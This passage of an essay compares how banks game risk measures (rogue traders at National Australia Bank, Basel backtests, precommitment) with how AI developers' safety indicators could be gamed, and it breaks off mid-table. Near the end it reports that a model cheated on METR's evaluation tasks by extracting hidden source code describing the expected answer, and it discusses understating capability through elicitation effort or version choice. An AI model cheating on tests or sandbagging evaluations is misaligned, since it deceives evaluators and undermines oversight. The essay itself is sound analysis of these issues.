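Large investors do not seem to share these habits. O’Connell and Teo (2009), in *Institutional Investors, Past Performance, and Dynamic Loss Aversion*, found that large institutions trading currencies aggressively reduced risk after losses. They attribute this to a version of loss aversion in which a recent loss makes the next one more painful, although others use loss aversion to explain gambling. Internal rules that force a fund to cut positions after losses would produce the same pattern.

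Locke and Mann (2005), in *Professional trader discipline and trade disposition*, studied whether floor traders avoid the costly mistakes of amateurs. The traders held losing positions longer than winning ones, but the researchers found no sign that this cost them money. The more disciplined traders were more successful later. This evidence is only partly contrary, since Garvey and colleagues cite other work by Locke and Mann in which traders took more risk after losses. Garvey and Murphy (2004), however, found in *Are Professional Traders Too Slow to Realize Their Losses?* that a team of professional stock traders lost profit by holding losing positions too long.

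Berlinger and colleagues studied 351 companies and financial firms that traded currency forwards with ING's Hungarian branch between 2008 and 2012. Across the whole group, they found no sign of gambling after losses. In the months when losses made a difference, clients reduced their positions. When the researchers analysed clients individually, 39.7% of those with enough trades took more risk after large losses, large gains or both. Based on their breakdown, about 30% did so after losses.

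That share may be too high. A client with large positions will have large gains and losses, and if its business keeps those positions large, its risk will appear to rise after gains and losses alike. Berlinger and colleagues controlled for each client's average position, which only partly solves this problem. Most clients were hedging their ordinary business and would need larger positions whenever that business grew.

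Individual traders can therefore differ greatly from the average. A bank with 100 cautious traders and one who gambles may still have a serious problem, because the gambler can lose more than the others earn.

### The missing test on bank desks

None of these studies examines a bank desk under a formal stop-loss limit, and studies that do are hard to find. The closest evidence is that Treasury desks reduced their positions as they used more of their value-at-risk (VaR) limits. But a desk can be near its VaR limit while making money, so this is weak evidence of how traders behave when facing a large loss.

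Bräuning and colleagues had data on trading desks' daily profits, but they used it to study how banks divide up VaR limits. Because banks move risk capacity towards more profitable types of trading, a losing desk might have less room to trade, and its risk would then fall after losses even if its traders wanted to gamble. A good test of whether losing traders gamble would have to allow for these shifts in capacity.

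Researchers could test whether stop-loss limits encourage gambling by comparing traders' risk just before and just after the loss count resets. If a bank limits losses to $10 million per calendar month, a trader who is $8 million down on 31 January has $2 million of room that day and $10 million on 1 February. The trader's loss for the year and distance from a bonus are the same on both days. A sudden fall in the trader's risk on 1 February would suggest that the nearby limit had encouraged gambling, and a sudden rise that it had encouraged caution. Researchers would need to know the stop-loss limits and have valuations that the traders could not influence.

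### National Australia Bank's currency options desk

In January 2004, National Australia Bank (NAB) announced that four traders on its currency options desk had hidden large losses. According to The Irish Times' *NAB traders exploited loopholes*, which describes an investigation by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, the traders escaped detection for up to three months before junior staff alerted managers. In September 2003 they hid a loss of A$35 million, and the desk showed an apparent profit of A$37 million for the year.

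That profit affected their pay. One of the four, Gianni Gray, received a net bonus of £36,000 for a year in which the true position was a loss of A$5 million, as Risk.net reports in *NAB 'rogue' currency options trader receives 16-month prison sentence*.

The losses grew quickly after September. The desk greatly increased its exposure to the US dollar in late 2003, and the dollar fell. *Australia's largest bank shaken by speculative trading losses* (Skeers, 2004), a World Socialist Web Site article that draws on PwC's findings, reports that the traders raised their risk to recover the first losses. They hid the new losses with fictitious trades. One false option trade between mid-December and early January created a profit of US$111 million on paper.

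Weak checks helped the traders. *Internal control of derivatives* (Rajwade, 2004) describes how the bank valued positions at wrong rates and back-office staff stopped some of their checks. When the bank revalued the desk's positions, it added A$175 million to the A$185 million loss it had first announced, according to East & Partners' *NAB confirms $360 million FX loss* (2004).

Hiding losses, as with the favourable valuations at JPMorgan, can make a stop-loss limit ineffective even without a sudden market move. A trader with a $10 million limit who has lost $8 million but reports $4 million appears to have $6 million of room left, not $2 million. Each hidden loss also strengthens the trader's motive to gamble, because an ordinary profit would no longer close the gap between actual and reported losses before someone discovers it.

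NAB's traders hid a loss and then made larger bets, which matches the theory. But this isn't evidence that a limit pushed them into gambling, because the bank barely enforced its limits. Skeers puts the desk's VaR cap at A$3.25 million and the number of breaches at about 800. Risk.net's *NAB publishes report on options losses* reports that managers identified breaches of VaR limits over two years and approved them. Australia's banking regulator found that the bank had no formal policy for dealing with breaches and criticised a "profit is king" attitude, according to *NAB releases Apra report*. The traders could have been protecting their bonuses, trying to break even or trying to avoid discovery, and any of these motives would have encouraged larger bets.

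Much of the public account comes from PwC, which NAB had hired. Catherine Walter, a director of NAB, objected in a letter reproduced by the Parliament of Australia that the bank could not present PwC's report as independent. The regulator's report supports the main criticisms of the bank's controls, and the criminal cases support the findings of false trades. FX Week's *Ex-NAB traders jailed* reports that all four traders received prison sentences, the longest being 44 months for David Bullen.

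### Making the gamble harder or less attractive

Banks can replace the single cut-off with a limit that shrinks as losses grow. Suppose no position may lose more than half of what the trader can still lose before the stop. A trader with a $10 million limit could risk $5 million at the start of the year, $3 million after losing $4 million, and $1 million after losing $8 million. The trader could never make the $12 million bet. With fair bets, the chance of recovering an $8 million loss would be at most 1 in 5.

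A shrinking limit has drawbacks. It forces traders to sell as prices fall, and a good trader who has had bad luck may resign rather than spend months recovering with tiny positions. The bank must also base the limit on the largest plausible loss, because a trader can sell options whose rare losses VaR does not count. Warnings alone may not help. Imas told Chicago Booth that a European rule requiring brokers to notify customers of large losses could lead those customers to take even more risk.

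Under independent valuation, staff outside the desk obtain prices and check models, so that the stop-loss limit applies to the real loss. Before reopening its options desk, NAB had to introduce independent approval of pricing models, a reliable source of valuation rates and tighter checks on internal trades, according to *NAB to reopen options desk*. These measures make losses harder to hide, though they do not change the wish to gamble. They work less well for instruments that rarely trade, because even an independent valuer has to choose from a range of prices.

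Deferred pay weakens the incentive to gamble, because the bank holds back part of each bonus for several years and cancels it if the trader breaches the limit. In the worked example, a trader who doesn't care about keeping the job would refuse the large bet if more than $267,000 of deferred pay were at stake. The threshold rises to $933,000 for a trader who values the job at $1 million and is certain to lose it without a win, because the bet offers a 40% chance of keeping the job.

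A chapter in *Financial Econometrics and Empirical Market Microstructure* recommends similar measures, including recovering bonuses already paid. It also proposes rewarding traders for sharing their forecasts with risk managers and committing to a loss limit in advance. The brokerage evidence suggests such a commitment works only if the trader can't revise it later.

The traders Garvey and colleagues studied bore all their own losses and still took slightly more risk after a bad morning, so deferred pay is unlikely to remove the psychological motives. It may also do little to deter a trader who plans to leave. In 2013 and 2014, a Deutsche Bank trader in Sydney made 85 false entries that showed more than A$31 million of profits and masked his losses. According to Australia's securities regulator (ASIC, 2019), he stood to gain higher incentive pay and a better record to show a prospective employer.

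## Rules meant to make banks report risk truthfully

A bank can discipline its own traders through their pay and by checking their valuations, but a supervisor sees only the bank's report, not its risk. If reporting more risk only raised a bank's required capital, every bank would report the lowest risk it could. The supervisor therefore has to penalize low reports, and the penalty has to be heavier for banks whose risk is high. Economists call a rule incentive-compatible if it makes telling the truth the bank's best choice.

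### When truth is the cheapest report

Sizova models a bank that makes an investment of size 1, which fails with probability ω. The bank knows ω, but the supervisor sees only the reported probability, ω′. The report determines how much capital the bank must hold, K(ω′), and the penalty it pays if the investment fails, T(ω′). A risk-neutral bank, which cares only about averages, has the payoff

1 − K(ω′) − ω × T(ω′)

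Truth-telling is the bank's best choice if, at every level of true risk,

K′(ω) = −ω × T′(ω)

where K′ and T′ are the rates at which capital and the penalty change as the report rises. When a bank lowers its report slightly, the capital it saves must equal the rise in the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it.

In Sizova's numerical example, scaled up to an investment of $100, a bank with a 40% chance of failure must hold $76.25 of capital if it reports truthfully. Reporting 39% would save it $0.61 of capital and raise the penalty by $1.54. Because the bank expects to pay the penalty 40% of the time, the lie raises its expected penalty by $0.62, slightly more than it saves. The table gives the total cost of larger misstatements, calculated from her formulas.

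| Reported chance of failure | Capital | Penalty if the investment fails | Total cost if the true chance is 30% | Total cost if the true chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $68.3 | $73.8 | **$90.5** | $97.8 |
| 40% | $76.3 | $50.7 | $91.5 | **$96.5** |
| 50% | $81.0 | $40.0 | $93.0 | $97.0 |

In both cases, reporting truthfully costs the bank least. But honest banks also pay the penalty when their investments fail, because the supervisor cannot tell bad luck from a false report. The penalty must be largest for banks that reported the least risk.

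A bank with a 50% chance of failure would face a total cost of $81 + 0.5 × $40 = $101, more than the whole investment. Sizova assumes banks would not take part on those terms, so the capital requirement has to stop rising at about $80. The penalty must then stop falling too, or the riskiest banks would all overstate their risk to get the lowest penalty.

Sizova also concludes that smaller penalties are enough for risk-averse banks, and that the Basel penalties assume banks are more risk-averse than they are. This part of the theory is doubtful because, as risk aversion shrinks to zero, the part of her penalty that varies with risk should approach its risk-neutral value, but her formula gives half that value. Solving her truth-telling condition directly, with the same capital schedule and minimum penalty, gives risk-averse banks a higher penalty. This problem doesn't affect her condition for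 risk-neutral banks.

The Basel backtest's capital charges alone cannot deter a bank from greatly understating its risk. The maximum add-on raises the charge by only a third, and the charge depends on the value-at-risk (VaR) that the bank itself reports. A bank with a true VaR of $100 million that reports less than $75 million therefore needs less capital, even after the maximum add-on, than if it had reported truthfully and received no add-on. Only closer scrutiny or the loss of permission to use its model can deter an understatement that large.

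### Audits, leverage ratios and fines

Theorists disagree about how well banks can be made to report truthfully, largely because they assume different supervisory powers. Cuoco and Liu (2006), in *An analysis of VaR-based capital requirements*, are among the most optimistic. In their model, a risk-averse bank chooses its investments and its reports together over time, under capital rules and a backtest like Basel's. They find that such rules can be very effective both at limiting risk and at getting the bank to reveal it, provided the bank has enough to lose from the penalties.

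In *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation*, Prescott (2004) considers a supervisor who can audit banks, and finds that audits should concentrate on the safest banks because they hold the least capital. Banks therefore have a reason to understate their risk but not to overstate it. Suppose a false report brings a fixed penalty of $50 million, and a risky bank saves $10 million by claiming to be safe or $4 million by claiming to be average. To deter these lies, the supervisor must audit at least 20% of the banks that claim to be safe, but only 8% of those that claim to be average.

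In *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, Blum (2008) assumes that supervisors often cannot identify or punish dishonest banks, and argues for a minimum capital ratio that ignores reported risk. Suppose a risky bank should hold capital worth 10% of its assets and a safe one 3%. A risky bank that claims to be safe can then hold 7 percentage points less capital, but a 5% minimum would reduce that to 5 points. The minimum also leaves banks with more capital from which to pay penalties. The drawback is that banks that really are safe must hold 5% instead of 3%.

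In an early version of his paper on the "hidden model" problem, Colliard warned that such minimums may increase total risk in the banking system. Banks constrained by a minimum lend less, which pushes up interest rates. Lending then becomes more profitable for other banks, which gives them more reason to adopt optimistic models. He proposed penalising banks that reported low risk and then suffered abnormal losses. Like Sizova's condition, this puts the largest penalties on the lowest reports.

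Fines may also have to apply to unusually good results. In Marshall and Prescott's model, banks differ in quality and choose how much risk to take. The supervisor fines low-quality banks for high returns, to discourage gambling, and high-quality banks for lower returns, to stop low-quality banks from imitating them. Fines and capital requirements together separate the two types much better than capital requirements alone. It would be hard to persuade a legislature to approve fines for high returns, though.

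### Letting the bank name its own maximum loss

The Federal Reserve's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) asked for comments on a rule that would spare regulators from judging banks' models. Under this rule, called precommitment, a bank would state the most it could lose from trading over the next three or six months, hold that much capital, and pay a penalty if it lost more. The bank's figure could reflect things a model leaves out, such as how quickly managers would cut positions in a crisis.

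If the fine is proportional to the excess loss, the bank minimises

k × C + f × (expected loss beyond C)

where C is the commitment, k is the cost of holding a dollar of capital for the period, and f is the fine per dollar of excess. It raises C until

k = f × (probability of losing more than C)

Suppose capital costs 1.25% a quarter and the regulator wants a bank's losses to exceed its commitment in only 1% of quarters. The fine should then be $1.25 for each dollar of excess loss. If quarterly results are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $100 million, the bank will commit $233 million. If capital becomes scarce and its cost rises to 5% a quarter, the bank will commit only $175 million under the same fine. Under precommitment, a bank therefore understates its risk most when capital is expensive, which is the weakness Begley and colleagues suspected in the VaR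 rules.

A bank close to insolvency is a more serious problem. Suppose two banks each commit $10 million and then make a bet that wins or loses $200 million with equal probability. The fine is $1 per dollar of excess loss.

| | Bank with $1 billion of equity | Bank with $40 million of equity |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' gain if the bet wins | $200 million | $200 million |
| Owners' loss if it fails, including the fine | $390 million | $40 million |
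| Average result for the owners | −$95 million | +$80 million |
| Average result if the fine is tripled | −$285 million | +$80 million |

A larger fine makes no difference to the weak bank, which cannot pay because the bet has already used up its equity, and deposit insurance covers much of the remaining loss. The Federal Reserve recognised this problem and asked whether to restrict the approach to adequately or well-capitalised banks.

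Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, calculated how fines would affect 12 hypothetical banks with different lending opportunities. Without capital rules, deposit insurance gave the banks a combined subsidy of 69, in arbitrary units of money. A fine of 1 per unit of excess loss reduced the subsidy to about 21. Doubling the fine reduced the subsidy to 11, but tripling the fine lowered it by less than 1 more, because a few banks still found it worthwhile to "go for broke". Kupiec and O'Brien concluded that such banks would need more direct regulation. They also suggested charging lower fines to banks with more equity and excluding the most indebted banks.

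The amounts depend on hypothetical loans and securities, but the pattern follows from limited liability. In some cases a bank could also move its risk from trading to lending, where the fine did not apply. Kupiec and O'Brien point out that all rules that treat trading separately have this weakness.

The fine may also fail to restrain a solvent bank, because it falls on the owners while traders and managers choose the risk. Daripa and Varotto (1998), in *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, find that owners can solve this with suitable pay if managers care only about money. If managers also want to become stars, tight control reduces the owners' profit, so the owners accept some chance of very large losses. Daripa and Varotto suggest putting a bank that exceeds its commitment on probation, under fixed capital rules, before it returns to precommitment. A manager who enjoys taking risk would then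 lose some freedom after a large loss, but this would not deter one who expected to leave soon.

A group of large banks began a pilot of precommitment, but regulators never adopted it.

### Whether penalties led banks to improve their models

The Basel Committee wanted its add-ons to encourage banks to keep improving their models. Sizova tested whether they do, using the 17 large banks and the model changes described earlier. Where banks disclosed the amounts, loosening a model saved an average of more than $125 million of capital, while tightening one added an average of about $50 million. The backtest add-on averaged at least $11 million per bank.

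The add-on applied only about 10% of the time. When it did apply, it averaged at least $110 million, close to the saving from a looser model. Sizova calls the add-on negligible for most banks, but her average includes all the quarters without one, so it reflects how rare add-ons were more than how small they were.

She mainly tests whether exceptions led banks to change their models. One more exception in the past year made a bank 10 percentage points less likely to change its model in a given quarter, and 4 points less likely to adopt a stricter one. Those effects are large, since banks changed their models about once every four quarters and tightened them about once every ten.

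The result depends heavily on the method. In a simple regression, the link between exceptions and switches to stricter models was almost exactly zero. But bad models cause exceptions and new models can prevent them, so Sizova needed a variable that affected model changes only through exceptions. She used the number of enforcement powers a country's supervisors had, multiplied by the past year's volatility in US share prices. However, volatile markets could give banks and supervisors other reasons to change a model or delay doing so. Sizova's 2021 draft, which covered 19 banks up to 2016, reported a small effect in the opposite direction, with exceptions making banks more likely to switch to stricter models.

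Sizova also found that a new model was generally followed by about a third fewer exceptions, but by more exceptions among banks already paying an add-on. She puts this at four times as many, but that figure compares the effect of a new model with and without an add-on. Her estimates imply that a bank paying an add-on had about twice as many exceptions as it would have had without the change. Leaving out the last quarter of 2008 shrinks the increase to about a third, so banks that changed their models in the worst of the crisis could account for much of it.

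### The US rule change of 2013

In January 2013, US regulators introduced a rule meant to measure trading risk better and make banks report it in more detail. It applied to all six US banks in Sizova's sample, so she compared them with the other 11. She reports that after the change, US banks had 50% more exceptions and reported 35% less risk.

More exceptions combined with lower VaR suggest that banks understated their risk rather than reduced it. However, the increase in exceptions is significant only at the 10% level, and that version of the analysis does not allow for lasting differences between banks. The estimated change in the logarithm of VaR is −0.30, which means VaR fell by 26%. The 35% figure is how much VaR would then have to rise to return to its previous level.

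The exceptions also started from a very low level. The sample average after 2010 was about 0.2 a quarter, compared with 0.63 for an accurate model. If US banks were near that average, a 50% increase would bring them to 0.3 a quarter, which still indicates overstated risk. The banks may just have reduced an excessive safety margin. At banks with larger trading businesses, VaR fell further but exceptions increased less or even decreased, which fits a real reduction in risk. The Volcker rule's restrictions on trading were being introduced in the same years.

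Sizova (2025) still lists the study as a working paper in her CV. In a newer abstract, on her website in June 2026, she writes that banks "systematically underreport risk" and do not improve their models despite pressure from regulators. She recommends more training for supervisors, because new models adopted under an add-on had fewer exceptions where supervisors were better trained. But the sample covers only six countries, so other national differences could easily explain this result. Her evidence gives little reason to think the add-ons improved banks' models, but it does not show that banks responded to them by hiding more risk.

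### What the current standard restricts

The newer Basel rules rely less on penalties and more on limiting banks' choices. A bank must calibrate expected shortfall, the basis of the main charge, to the most severe 12-month period for its portfolio since at least 2007, so it can no longer lower the charge by waiting for a turbulent year to drop out of its data. The rules also set the period over which each type of risk must be measured, which gives the bank less choice over how to scale up short-term losses.

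Correlation assumptions also matter less. Half of the charge comes from the bank's own estimate for the whole portfolio, and half from adding up separate estimates for interest rates, shares, currencies and other classes of risk. In the earlier example, two positions each had a measured risk of $50 million. If they belong to different classes, lowering the correlation between them from 0.5 to 0.2 now reduces the combined figure by 5%, compared with 11% before. The bank can still choose its correlations within each class.

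Each desk must also pass a profit-and-loss attribution test, which checks whether the risk model covers what the desk actually trades. Every day, the bank calculates the profit or loss on the previous day's positions twice, once with the pricing systems used for its accounts and once with the simpler pricing in its risk model. It then compares 250 days of results in two ways:

- **Rank correlation** measures whether the two methods put good and bad days in the same order. A desk needs more than 0.80 for green and falls into red below 0.70.
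- **The largest gap between the two distributions** is the biggest difference in the share of days below any given result. It must be under 9 percentage points for green, and red begins above 12.

A desk in the red zone on either measure must use the regulators' standard formula, and a desk in the middle zone pays a surcharge. If traders hold an option whose value depends on something the risk model leaves out, the two sets of results should diverge. This makes it harder to hide risk in positions the model does not cover.

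The attribution test cannot detect volatility estimates that are too low, because both calculations it compares use actual market movements. It is also fairly tolerant of differences in scale. If the risk model shrank every gain and loss by 20% and results were normally distributed, the rank correlation would be perfect and the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions would be about 5 percentage points, well within the green zone. The desk would average about 8 exceptions a year at the 99% level, within its limit of 12. The bank-wide backtest might catch the problem, unless more cautious models at other desks offset it.

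### The 72.5% floor

The output floor limits how much a bank can reduce its total risk-weighted assets by using internal models. The total must be at least 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give.

Suppose the standard formulas give a bank $900 billion of risk-weighted assets for loans and $100 billion for trading. Its floor is 72.5% of the total, or $725 billion. If the bank's own models give $700 billion for loans and $60 billion for trading, its total is $760 billion, and it could cut the trading figure to $25 billion before reaching the floor. A bank whose loan models already put it at the floor would gain nothing from a lower trading figure. The floor therefore restrains trading models only indirectly, and it restrains them most at banks whose models greatly reduce the figure for loans.

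When the floor sets a bank's capital requirement, the bank no longer has a reason to understate risk to reduce its capital, but it also gets no reward for measuring risk well. Its requirement depends on the standard formulas, so it may prefer positions whose risk those formulas underestimate. This drawback is greater with the leverage ratio, which doesn't account for risk at all.

| Way of looking safer | Main restriction | What remains possible |
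|---|---|---|
| Using calm data | Calibration to a period of stress | Risks that did not appear in that period |
| Assuming low correlations | Partial adding-up of risk classes | Low correlations within a class |
| Taking positions with rare, large losses | Expected shortfall | Losses missing from the data |
| Leaving a risk out of the model | Attribution test | Risks that the bank's accounts also misprice |
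| Choosing a low estimate of any kind | Output floor | Understatement down to the floor |
| Shrinking for the reporting date | Averaging, where rules require it | Trimming on dates that still count |
| Raising a desk's limit or gambling near a stop-loss | None of these capital rules | Depends on the bank's own controls |

Few of the market-risk restrictions were in force in late 2026. The internal-model rules were due in the European Union in 2027 and in Britain in 2028, and the US proposal had no start date. The EU's output floor began at 50% in 2025 and was due to reach 72.5% in 2030, and Britain planned to introduce its floor in 2027. A US law of 2010 stops the largest banks' capital requirements from falling below those that apply to banks generally, but it has done little to restrain trading models because both requirements have been calculated from the bank's own VaR.

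### The case for keeping internal models

Regulators could stop banks from manipulating their models by requiring every bank to use the standard formula. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, argued that internal models should bring capital charges closer to banks' true risk and let supervisors compare risk across banks and over time. The first claim has some merit. Two unrelated positions that each have a VaR of $50 million have a combined VaR of about $71 million, but a formula that adds them gives $100 million. Daripa and Varotto made this objection to the standard rules of the 1990s, which set capital charges too high for large, diversified banks. The current standard formula recognises some offsetting within each class of risk but still adds the classes together.

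The claim about comparison looks weaker now, because Mariathasan and colleagues found that banks' choice of method was associated with large differences in reported VaR. The European Central Bank also found faults in banks' internal models during a review that began in 2016. Its most severe findings on market risk concerned VaR calculations, according to Risk.net's *Getting risk models runway ready*.

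Under a standard formula, a bank could no longer choose its own risk estimate, but it could still choose its positions. Kupiec and O'Brien warned that inaccurate standard charges distort investment and encourage banks to look for trades whose charges are too low for their risk. Because every bank would face the same formula, many might find the same trades. An internal model at least gives supervisors a second figure to compare with the standard one, and maintaining the model requires the bank to keep people who can measure its risk.

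## Goodhart's law and the indicators of AI risk

When a supervisor ties capital requirements to a measure of risk, banks gain from lowering that measure, whether or not their actual risk falls. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described the general problem in 1975. Goodhart's law says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it as a target for control.

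Goodhart was writing about the money supply. Around 1970, British data suggested a fairly stable relationship between the quantity of money and later changes in output and prices. The authorities hoped to steer the economy by controlling the quantity of money, but the relationship broke down. This can happen when limits on bank deposits push savers and borrowers towards close substitutes that the statistics leave out. Goodhart later added that officials with a target also like to claim success, and may overlook manipulation that lets them do so.

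In *The Emperor has no Clothes*, Daníelsson (2001) offered a corollary to Goodhart's law for finance: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." His argument applies even when nobody misreports, because risk forecasts lead traders to buy or sell, which moves prices. In the Russian crisis of 1998, the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40. A bank using half its value-at-risk (VaR) limit on such assets would have jumped to 125% of the limit and had to sell a fifth of them to return to it. When many banks with similar models sell at once, prices fall further than any of the models predicted.

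Daníelsson's corollary is stronger than his evidence supports. In his other example, the 1987 stock market crash, many investors chose the same hedging strategy, and he accepts that regulation played no direct part. Risk models can also be inaccurate when nobody has a reason to distort them. When he tested standard models on market prices from the 1990s, one common type produced between 0.37 and 2.18 times the expected number of exceptions, depending on the asset and the length of the data.

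### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four mechanisms.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Banking example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a good score also selects for measurement error | A trader picks the portfolio with the lowest estimated VaR and so favours markets whose risk the data understate |
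| Extremal | Selection leads into a region where the old relationship does not hold | A search for low VaR ends in positions with rare, very large losses |
| Causal | The regulator's intervention changes the relationship | Common VaR limits make banks sell together in a crisis |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | Banks trim their balance sheets at year-end to lower their G-SIB scores |

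The regressional effect follows from a simple model in which the measure equals the true value plus random error. Suppose the true VaR of the available portfolios averages $10 million with a standard deviation of $1 million, and the error also has a standard deviation of $1 million. If both are normally distributed, a portfolio measured at $8 million has an expected true VaR of $9 million. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

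Their categories include a teacher who changes students' grades. For judging banks, it helps to separate such falsification from cases where the number is correct but no longer indicates what it used to. Year-end trimming is the clearest Goodhart effect in this narrower sense. The banks' reported totals were accurate, but they became a worse guide to the rest of the year after capital requirements began to depend on them. The hidden losses at National Australia Bank and the generous valuations at JPMorgan were misreporting.

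The VaR models that adjusted too slowly in 2008 fit neither description, since they would have been just as slow if no one had used them for control. The extra exceptions that Begley and colleagues found at banks with depleted equity could come from misreporting or honest error. Most US trading desks operate far below their VaR limits, so people do not always visibly game a number that has serious consequences.

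### Indicators in AI safety frameworks

The companies that develop the most capable AI models also produce many of the numbers that outsiders use to judge the risk those models pose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more dangerous. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require these frameworks, but the companies still write them.

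*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well safeguards work, such as the number of times users get round a model's restrictions each month. The framework pairs thresholds for the two indicators, so that a given level of danger requires a given level of control.

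In their fictional example, a model that solves 60% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test called Cybench triggers a security standard meant to keep the risk of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the developer cannot meet the standard, it must stop development until it can. Counts of real incidents can serve as further indicators once a model is in use.

The capability score here corresponds to VaR, and the safeguards correspond to capital. A developer whose model scores 59% avoids paying for safeguards that a developer whose model scores 61% must fund. Campos and colleagues also warn that staff at each level of management have an incentive to pass on good news, which can lead a company's leaders to underestimate its risk.

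But the link between score and danger is far less exact for AI models than for banks. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such quantitative links are hard to establish with current methods, and they found that no AI developer had explicitly set the kind of risk tolerance they recommend. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies the same concepts to developers' safety frameworks. Incentives also differ, because developers want customers to know how capable their models are, while banks have no such reason to publicize a high value at risk (VaR). Developers are tempted to have their models score well on useful tasks but stay under the thresholds for dangerous ones, which is difficult when both depend on the same skills.

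### How hard a developer tries

A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its abilities. A model might solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks with one attempt at each, and 65% with better tools and repeated attempts. If stronger safeguards are required at 60%, the choice of method determines whether the developer must add them. This resembles a bank's choice between two defensible VaR models.

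Campos and colleagues want developers to estimate the most a model can do, putting as much effort into elicitation as a likely attacker would. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, gave testers specific numbers, such as 1% of computing power for elicitation and a sixfold buffer below a threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced these numbers in October 2024 with a general duty to match the efforts of potential adversaries. The company explained that specific methods may become outdated and that the science was too immature to justify a precise buffer.

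The newer rule could require more effort than the old one if attackers would spend heavily, and it is harder for an outsider to check. The change shows that developers have the discretion banks had over their models, but it is not evidence that Anthropic used that discretion to obtain lower scores.

### Which version, and when

A bank can shrink its balance sheet for 31 December and expand it again in January. An AI developer can choose which version of a model to test and when, although it cannot make a finished model less capable for a day. If it tested five equally capable versions, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in each score from random error, and reported only the lowest score, it would understate the model's ability by about 3.5 points on average.

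In October 2024, Anthropic extended the permitted interval between its comprehensive assessments from three to six months' worth of improvements made after a model's initial training. A large enough increase in the computing power used for training would still trigger an earlier assessment. The company said the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequency over thoroughness. Under the current policy, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, and since July 2026 the report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The latest report could therefore be based on information about seven months old just before the next one appears.

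Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. This requirement closes much of the gap, though the company decides what counts as significant. Nothing in its stated reasons suggests that it chooses dates to make its models look safer, as banks near a G-SIB threshold appear to do. In one outside evaluation in 2026, OpenAI gave the testers the final version of its model, so the concern about versions does not apply to that evaluation.

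### Thresholds that change as they come near

Raising a limit is the channel with the closest documented parallel in AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to keep this commitment regardless of what its competitors did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update so far.

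Anthropic now commits to delaying development or deployment for safety in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic's own are weaker. It says it would also consider pausing in other cases. Its more ambitious safeguards have become recommendations for the whole industry.

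Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its models had approached some thresholds, but tests did not clearly show whether they had crossed them. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety. One company alone might be unable to achieve some safeguards for more advanced models, such as security against the most capable state hackers. The company said it could have defined those safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

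The blogger thezvi takes a harsher view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company has given up on hard commitments and that it changed requirements "somewhat when inconvenient". Anthropic confirms the timing, saying it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. But the company announced and explained the change, and did not report a false number. The closest banking comparison is a manager who raises a desk's limit because rivals have higher ones. Whether that is wise depends on the argument about rivals, but either way the original limit no longer constrains the desk.

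In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, the same month it first put that level of safeguards into effect. The company reasoned that the relevant biological and chemical threats were more likely to come from many users bypassing a model's restrictions than from a few employees stealing it.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified when it would consider AI research automated. One test is whether AI has plausibly helped to double the overall rate of progress. If progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI tools, and the tools restore it to that rate, the threshold is not met, even though AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect accelerating self-improvement, and in this case progress might just continue steadily. That is a sensible aim, but the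 indicator will give later warning of how much research AI already does.

Not all revisions went in this direction. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and another for weapons development in 2025, and in April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, request outside reviews. Mariathasan and colleagues looked for a pattern in 252 changes to banks' risk models, but eight revisions by one company are too few for a similar test.

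### Caution when the tests were unclear

Anthropic says that it applied the stricter safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It describes biology as a "zone of ambiguity", because its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge but passing does not prove that they are dangerous. It activated its third-level safeguards in May 2025. A bank that took the same precaution would report the higher of two defensible VaR estimates.

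This suggests that developers do not always prefer the lower risk estimate. However, Anthropic says that these safeguards came at a reasonable cost and that those required at higher levels may not. Banks, too, were mostly cautious when they had plenty of capital. So the precautionary decisions do not show what a developer would do if the stricter classification meant delaying an important model for a year.

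### Eleven hours or more than 270

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the result depended on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

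| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
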